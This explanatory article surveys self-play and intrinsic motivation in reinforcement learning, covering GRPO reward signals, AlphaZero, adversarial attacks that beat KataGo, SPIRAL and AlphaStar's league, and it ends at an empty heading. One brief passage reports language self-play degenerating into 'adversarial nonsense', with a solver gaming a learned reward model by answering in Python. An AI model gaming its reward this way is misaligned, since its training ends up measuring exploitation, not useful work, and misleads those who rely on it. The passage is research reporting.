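# Self-play and intrinsic motivation as routes to open-ended self-improvement in reinforcement learning agents

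## What it means for an agent to train itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. People usually choose what the agent practises on and what counts as success, but some agents do part of this themselves. They play against copies of themselves, set their own problems, or compute a reward from their own learning, which can let them keep improving for a time without new material from people. Board-game programs did this first, and language models now do it with mathematics and code.

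An agent's *policy* is the function that chooses its actions, today usually a neural network with very many adjustable parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, or one complete game, sampled from the policy. The *reward* is the score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) and a rollout is a finished answer. The reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance when a *verifier* confirms that the answer is right. A verifier is a procedure outside the policy, such as a program that runs the model's code.

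The policy picks its actions with some randomness, so repeated attempts at one task differ. After each attempt, or rollout, the training algorithm works out which change to the parameters would make that rollout more probable. It takes a small step in that direction if the reward exceeded a reference value, the baseline, and in the opposite direction if the reward fell short. The step is proportional to (R − b) ∇log π, where R is the reward, b is the baseline, and π is the probability that the policy gave to the rollout. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. The update can only strengthen or weaken behaviour that the policy has already produced, and doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline for each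 one.

Tasks, rewards and update rule together make up the *training signal*: everything that determines how the policy changes.

### Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 3 attempts succeed, the average reward is 3/8. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting that average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) simplifies the advantage of a correct answer to the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones, which here is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Each wrong answer gets about −0.77. If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

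Between those extremes, the signal varies in strength. With k successes out of 8, the positive advantages add up to √(k(8 − k)), which is 4 when half the attempts succeed and about 2.6 when only one does. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also finds that the signal peaks when half the attempts succeed, and it calls problems that the model almost never solves the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

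Groups without a reward signal are common. If each of 8 attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 92% for one it solves once in a hundred. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model on grade-school mathematics, and 69% were all right or all wrong. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used groups of 8 in a longer run and found no reward signal in 59% of 16,882 training steps, with the share rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. The rise is consistent with the model mastering more of its problem set, but the count does not separate groups that were all right from groups that were all wrong.

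Part of the trouble is that GRPO scores each answer against its group's average. When Nie and colleagues replaced that average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always counted +1 and a wrong one −1, accuracy with groups of four rose from 28% to 74%. With groups of eight, the two methods were much closer, at 82% and 86%. But the change mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. In a separate comparison, it raised the chance that a single answer was right by 11.9 percentage points, but the chance that at least one of 100 was right by only 2.2. No amount of sampling yields a signal on a problem the model has zero chance of solving, and a problem it always solves has no failures to correct. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes some of the unsolvable problems solvable by giving the model the start of a reference solution, but this requires a solution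 to be available already.

To keep learning, an agent needs either new tasks of the right difficulty or some other source of reward. Self-play is the main way to get the tasks, and intrinsic motivation is the main way to get the reward.

### Self-play and intrinsic motivation

In *symmetric self-play*, an agent trains by playing against current or past copies of itself. The opponent gets stronger whenever the agent does, so nobody has to tune the difficulty. Against an exact copy, each side should win half of the decided games, which is where the learning signal is strongest. AlphaZero later used this method to reach superhuman play in chess and Go. However, an agent that has stopped improving also wins half of its decided games against itself, so measuring progress requires an outside opponent.

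*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an IBM program that learned this way. The program looked a few moves ahead and rated the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. For self-play it split into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated the learning as having gone wrong and deleted Alpha's most important weight. After 28 games in the first series of tests, people who played against the program rated it a better-than-average player.

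Samuel fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage rather than letting the program learn it, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would learn to play "a better and better give-away game". Self-play provides an agent with opponents, but the goal of the game has to come from elsewhere.

IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* traces the history from Samuel to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro's team at IBM developed in the 1990s and that also learned by self-play. Tesauro called games "closed or trivial problems", which fairly explains why self-play became established in games, where the rules generate every position and determine who won.

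Outside games, there is often no such referee, or the reward is so rare that an agent acting at random never receives it. *Intrinsic motivation* means rewarding the agent for something about its own learning or experience instead of success at an outside task. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) starts from an idea that Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990. The agent has a world model, a module that predicts what will happen next, and receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The agent therefore seeks out situations it cannot predict. As the world model learns to predict them, the rewards shrink, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on.

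Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails where the environment contains noise. Learning cannot make random events predictable, so the agent keeps receiving reward and stays where it is. Schmidhuber's correction was to reward improvement in the predictions, so that the agent gains nothing from noise or from events the model already predicts well. He tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly deterministic, where the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

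*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) combined self-play with intrinsic motivation. In *asymmetric self-play*, one role, the *proposer*, sets tasks, another, the *solver*, attempts them, and both learn. In this paper, the proposer acts in an environment and then stops, and the solver must either undo what the proposer did or, after a reset, repeat it. Neither role receives any outside reward. The solver loses points for each step it takes. The proposer's reward is the solver's time minus its own, or zero if that is negative, so it does best by finding the simplest task that the solver cannot yet do.

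The resulting sequence of tasks is a *curriculum*, and it matters that the proposer learns. In a toy hallway of 25 positions, a proposer that moved at random helped the solver at first but later held it back, because it never set long journeys. A learning proposer moved on to harder tasks, and the solver eventually did about as well as an agent that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions. Language models that set their own problems use other proposer rewards but keep the same division between proposing and solving.

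### Curiosity and confidence

Recent work on language models uses the word "intrinsic" for two different kinds of reward. A *curiosity reward* is given for novelty, surprise or learning progress, while a *confidence reward* is given for certainty or for agreement among a model's own answers. Yang and colleagues list both kinds in a single table of intrinsic motivation methods, including i-MENTOR, which rewards a chain of reasoning for being hard to predict, and INTUITOR, which trains a model using only its own certainty as the reward.

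A curiosity reward like Schmidhuber's favors uncertainty and shrinks as the agent learns, which pushes the agent towards something new. A confidence reward favors certainty and grows as the model's answers converge, whether or not they converge on the truth. A typical failure for a curious agent is therefore to get stuck on noise, while a model rewarded for confidence can become surer of its mistakes.

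There is still a reasonable case for rewarding confidence. As Yang and colleagues point out, novelty is hard to define for a model already trained on much of the internet, and a model can score well on some novelty measures by writing gibberish. Their table also includes a hybrid, DACE, which rewards certainty on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones. Schmidhuber's 1991 system also had a "confidence module", but the system rewarded the change in confidence rather than the level, so an agent could not keep collecting reward by staying confident.

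### Open-ended, bounded and recursive improvement

People who build such systems often hope they will be *open-ended*, a term long used loosely in artificial life research. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines it precisely. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, game strategies or successive versions of a policy, while an observer watches and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

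The loss ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t. Novelty means that for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) for any t < t′ < T, so seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A television showing random static fails on novelty because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and is no longer surprised. A television that keeps switching arbitrarily between unrelated channels fails on learnability because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

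AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, meets this definition even though it could only play Go, because it kept finding strategies that beat human players and they could learn from its moves. A system whose products humans can no longer understand stops being open-ended for human observers, even if it keeps improving. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, want a definition based on a system's internal workings, specifically whether it can recombine a small set of basic operations into an unlimited range of solutions. They object that existing systems mostly replay whole skills.

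Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition of open-endedness only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion simulated task variants. Its novelty began to plateau after about a month because it lacked richer tasks and a larger network.

How far an agent can improve is a separate question from how fast it improves. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of skill in its first round of training, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. Its improvement is *bounded*, because it keeps improving forever but never passes 2 units. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, improvement is *unbounded*. The total eventually passes any number, although each unit takes more rounds than the one before. Improvement is *recursive* when each gain makes the next one easier, so that gains tend to grow. Recursive improvement may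 still be bounded, if it speeds up for a while and then reaches a limit.

Self-play alone gives little reason to expect the recursive improvement behind the old worry about an "intelligence explosion". Samuel thought that it "should become harder and harder for Alpha to improve its game". Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a finite, deterministic environment their two roles reach an equilibrium where the solver knows the fastest route between any two states and the proposer earns nothing, so the curriculum ends.

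In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study bounded improvement, meaning improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. They contrast this with systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of their own improvement. They rank the signals that can stand in for human judgment, from proof checkers to tests and program execution, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence. Stronger self-improvement tends to go with higher-ranked signals. They present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law, but it suggests that the source of the reward matters at least as much as the supply of tasks.

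Three questions therefore separate one self-training system from another. Who supplies the tasks? Who supplies the reward? And can the agent change either?

Samuel's program shows why the last question matters even for a simple system. The program rated positions with a formula, which it revised to make the rating of the current position agree with the rating a few moves later. A formula that gave every position the same rating would meet this goal perfectly but be useless for choosing a move. Samuel noted in a footnote that the program might settle on quantities that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. The piece-advantage term prevented this, because Samuel had forced it into the formula and the program could not remove it.

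## AlphaZero: learning board games by playing against a copy

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from the games of human experts and then from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

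Both programs add a search to symmetric self-play. The search looks ahead from each position and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. The network then trains to match them, so it learns which moves would have been better. It could not learn this from the reward alone.

### The training loop

The network takes a position s and returns a probability p for each move and a value v. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before each move, the program improves on these probabilities with a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in a series of simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, and AlphaZero ran 800.

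Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position new to the search. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has taken it. The bonus first steers the search towards moves that the network favours, then shrinks with each visit, so moves that lead to good positions receive most of the visits. At the new position, the network outputs move probabilities and a value, and the program uses the value to update Q for each move along the path.

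When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities π, where each move's share is proportional to N^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly π favours the most visited move. The program picks its move at random from π, the same network plays the other side in the same way, and so on until the game ends. The rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position in the game becomes a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

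l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value. The cross-entropy, −πᵀ log p, is the sum of −π log p over all moves and is smallest when p equals π. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large parameters to reduce overfitting, and the constant c sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search visits them 60, 30 and 10 times. With τ = 1, the target π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, it would be sharper, about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first two moves started with equal probabilities, but the search visited the first twice as often because the positions it led to looked better. With τ = 1, the cross-entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.99, and would fall to about 0.90 if the network matched the target exactly. A training step changes the raw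 scores used to compute the three probabilities in proportion to π − p, which is +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the first move becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

Suppose the network's value v for this position was 0.2, and the player to move went on to lose. The value error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v. But the first move still becomes more likely, because its target comes from the search, not the result. An update based only on the result would have made every move in the lost game less likely, including the good ones.

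Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator". In their tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Training teaches the network to predict the result of a 1,600-simulation search without searching, and the next search starts from the improved network. The loop would stall if the search returned the same probabilities as the network. This could happen even when a better move exists, because a move that the network gives a probability near zero gets few visits, and the search may miss its value. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position during training.

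### What the loop achieved and why it worked

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, the second with a network twice as deep. After 36 hours of training, the first version overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. The second version faced AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
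|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 91.2% of games won |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | – | AlphaGo Zero, first run | 61% of games won |

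*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports AlphaZero's training times and match results. The numbers of chess and shogi games come from the preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The chess run lasted nine hours, but 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel, so it used about five years of chip time.

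DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate expert moves. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train from scratch. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

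Stockfish again leads the engine championships, according to the release notes for Stockfish 19, but it has adopted some of AlphaZero's approach since 2018. The notes for Stockfish 18 describe training its networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style.

The loop works so well partly because the rules are exact. AlphaZero can search many moves ahead without any error about the resulting positions. The result of a finished game is also certain, so training moves even poor initial value estimates towards actual results. Self-play also keeps the opponent's strength matched to the agent's at every stage.

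The preprint lists few other human inputs: an encoding of the board and moves, a limit on game length, and a scale for the exploration noise. The agent gets its tasks from playing against its copy and its reward from the rules of the game. It changes the tasks by getting better, but it cannot change the reward.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

An idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, self-play can fall far short of that ideal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu developed and trained in AlphaZero's style.

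KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and that few in the Go world had expected him to win.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. In their method, called *victim-play*, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires running that network but not seeing its parameters. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers trained it against increasingly strong versions of KataGo and then let KataGo search more.

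Their first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, territory does not count if enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

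A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This *cyclic* adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. Giving KataGo 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, only reduced the adversary's win rate to 95.7%. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the original KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins come from a specific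 weakness in KataGo. Cycles like this, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, led DeepMind to train AlphaStar against a league of opponents.

People can carry out the attack by hand. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, seven more than Shin had received. Other players used the same attack against several other leading programs.

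In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved network it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later attacked networks that had trained on many more such positions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One adversary won 65% of games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. Wu added examples of the new attack to the training games, but another variant won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations.

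In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This defence made attacks take more computing power but did not remove the weakness. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary that used less than 5% as much computing power still won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, although it won only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096.

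Wu had suggested that the network's design might be the cause. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original adversary rarely beat it, but a retrained one won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

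A hybrid design may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network and cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. The transformer looked much safer against an old attack than against a new one, so a new attack may succeed against the hybrid more than 24% of the time.

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they leave open that the fault may lie with deep learning in general. Their explanation is plausible because if both copies misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to set the trap, and neither loses the games that would correct the mistake. The reward in these games was always accurate, but the agent lacked an opponent that would lead it into the positions it misjudged.

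### The same scheme in language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric self-play to language models. The games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker game with three cards) and a simple negotiation game, all played in text. One model plays both sides, with a prompt that assigns its role. It writes out its reasoning before each move and receives a reward only at the end of the game, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. The model has no tree search to supply better moves, so it learns from the result alone.

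SPIRAL, like AlphaZero, uses the exact rules of a game to determine who wins. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead used a learned reward model to score a solver's answers to instructions written by a proposer. In some runs, play degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Adding a separate quality score stabilised the training.

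An exact referee does not make SPIRAL's training stable by itself, because the two roles in a game may have unequal chances. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, moving first is an advantage. The two rewards in each game add up to zero, so a baseline averaged over both roles is also zero, and the player who moves first gets credit for its position as well as for its play. Liu and colleagues' remedy, *role-conditioned advantage estimation*, keeps a separate baseline b for each game and role and updates it after every game:

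b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b

A is the advantage, and α controls how slowly the baseline changes. If the first player's rewards average +0.3, its advantage is +0.7 for a win and −1.3 for a loss. The second player's baseline is −0.3, so its advantage is +1.3 for a win and −0.7 for a loss.

Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average score rose from 40% to 47%.

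Liu and colleagues then tested whether playing the games had improved the models' performance on other tasks. They used eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and compared SPIRAL with models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Training took only 400 steps.

| Model | Average before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After SPIRAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
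| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to habits of reasoning that carry over from games. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The labels show that the same habits occur in games and mathematics, but not that playing the games caused them to appear in the mathematics.

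Alternatively, SPIRAL may mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has. The large gains all occurred in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. Before SPIRAL training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5%. The instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% across six games without SPIRAL, close to the 59.5% that SPIRAL reached. Training on Kuhn poker alone also raised the 4B model's reasoning average to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so it is unlikely to have taught the model that much new mathematics.

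The choice of opponent did matter, however. Training against random opponents led to collapse, and training against fixed language models brought some gains but then plateaued, so not just any reward would have drawn out the same abilities. The self-play model kept winning 51–52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues read this as continued learning, but results against a near-copy are a poor measure of progress.

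Self-play seems to have provided a reward that stayed informative while the base models learned to reason at length. The models that had already learned to do this gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points, which is probably a better estimate of how much the models learned from the games themselves.

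## AlphaStar: a league of opponents to break cycles

Plain self-play relies on the assumption that an agent gets better at a game if each new version beats the last. This fails when strategies form a cycle, as with KataGo, which beats human amateurs but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Games with such cycles are *non-transitive*. Cycles arise in ordinary play in the video game StarCraft II, because most kinds of army lose to some other kind. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's top human league in 2019, trained against a league of opponents, including some that trained only to find its weaknesses.

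### Why the latest copy is a poor opponent

An agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will, if trained against itself, learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before, but after a thousand rounds the agent is no better than when it started. It learns to beat its current self and loses the ability to beat an older one, a problem that *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of the project, calls forgetting.

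*Fictitious play* avoids this by having the agent play the best response to the average of all its past moves. It starts with rock and answers with paper. Paper is still the best move against an even mixture of rock and paper, so the agent plays it again. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the agent switches at every tie, it plays scissors three times in a row, then rock three times, then paper three times, and repeats this cycle. After 96 rounds it has played rock 31 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times. The share of each move approaches one third, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

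The agent's current move still cycles, and only the average over its history settles. Getting a strong player therefore requires keeping the old versions and picking among them, or training a policy to imitate the mixture. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes the agent's direction of learning as a weighted average of its best responses to every past version. Equal weights give ordinary fictitious play, while weights that favour recent versions bring the agent closer to plain self-play.

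### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, gave a general account of such games. They assign each pair of agents a score φ(v, w), such as the probability that v beats w minus ½, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating f and the score is the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

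A game is *cyclic* if every agent's scores average zero over all opponents, so wins against some are offset by losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An agent's rating is its average score against all agents. The transitive part of a score between two agents is the difference in their ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

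Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. The scores are φ(A, B) = 0.4, φ(B, C) = 0.4 and φ(A, C) = −0.1. Averaging each agent's scores over all three agents, with zero for an agent against itself, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The ratings alone predict that A beats C in 70% of games, but A actually loses 60%. Subtracting the rating differences from the scores leaves 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

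Self-play suits the transitive part of a game, where an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. In a purely cyclic game, no single agent is better than another, so Balduzzi and colleagues measured the progress of populations instead. They compared training methods on two games about dividing limited resources, in which cycles are very common. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent. When they kept all its past versions as a population, it slightly outperformed fictitious play in one of the games, Colonel Blotto.

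The best method trained each useful agent against the opponents that it already beat or tied. Training rock against scissors, for example, makes it a better rock and preserves the population's variety, whereas training it against paper pushes it towards scissors. Training every agent against the opponents that beat it makes the whole population more alike.

### The spinning top

How cyclic a game is may depend on how well the players play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, and near perfect play. It is widest in between, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses.

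The cycles in the middle can be extremely long. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player uses its stones to encode a number on its own half of the board. Both then consult a fixed table that gives the winner for each pair of numbers, and play to produce that result. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle through every number. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that a training method cannot feasibly work through all the cycles one by one.

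The picture also implies how large a population needs to be. In a simplified version, strategies lie in layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors. An agent training against one of these can win by switching to another, and may never leave the layer. If the population contains all three, the next agent can beat them all only with a strategy from a higher layer. A population that starts below the widest layer may therefore need to be as large as that layer, while one that starts above it can be smaller, and needs fewer members as the agents improve. Search or imitation of human players can start an agent higher up, which may be why AlphaZero could train against a single opponent.

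Czarnecki and colleagues tested this using match results between about 1,000 sampled agents per game. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that differed between games, training almost always reached the strongest strategies. The agents came from search programs of varying strength, and the Go board was only 3×3, so the results give little indication of how large a population full-sized Go would need. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in online games between people on Lichess, with the most cycles at middling ratings.

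KataGo's defeats do not fit the layered version, in which a program that loses to amateurs could never beat a superhuman one. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, which requires only that a stronger group do at least as well overall as a weaker group. Under this version, a weak player can have a trick that beats a stronger one, so a high position on the spinning top does not make an agent safe from weaker opponents.

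### How AlphaStar's league worked

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) estimates that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A game takes thousands of actions, and the basic reward comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

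An agent starting from random play would almost never find a working strategy, so AlphaStar began by imitating people. It learned to predict the actions of the top 22% of players in 971,000 recorded games, then trained further on 16,000 wins by very strong players. The resulting policy already ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning could still have narrowed this range of strategies. An agent that is good with ground units will usually lose its first games with aircraft, so ordinary training discourages it from learning to use them. To counter this, Vinyals and colleagues sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a build order (the order in which a player makes buildings and units) from a human game. They also penalized all agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy.

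The league had twelve learning agents and regularly added frozen copies of them as permanent opponents. StarCraft II has three playable races with different units, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
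| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or past ones if it rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Each time |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

Main exploiters look for flaws in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither type has to play well in general. DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's mistakes.

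Fictitious play would choose among past players with equal probability, and many games would go to opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar used *prioritised fictitious self-play* instead. Agent A meets a past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to, and more strongly so for larger p. Suppose A beats three opponents in 95%, 50% and 10% of games. With p = 1, they receive about 3%, 34% and 62% of the games. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives them 12%, 65% and 23%. It favours evenly matched opponents, whose results are the most informative, and AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

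The first weighting pushes an agent to do well against its hardest opponent, not just on average. By the end the league held almost 900 players, so under equal weighting a single new counter-strategy would have appeared in about one game in 900, and an agent could have ignored it with little effect on its overall results. Balduzzi and colleagues got their best results with the opposite approach to weaknesses. Focusing on them probably worked for AlphaStar because the exploiters and the human data kept strategies varied.

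### What the league and the human data contributed

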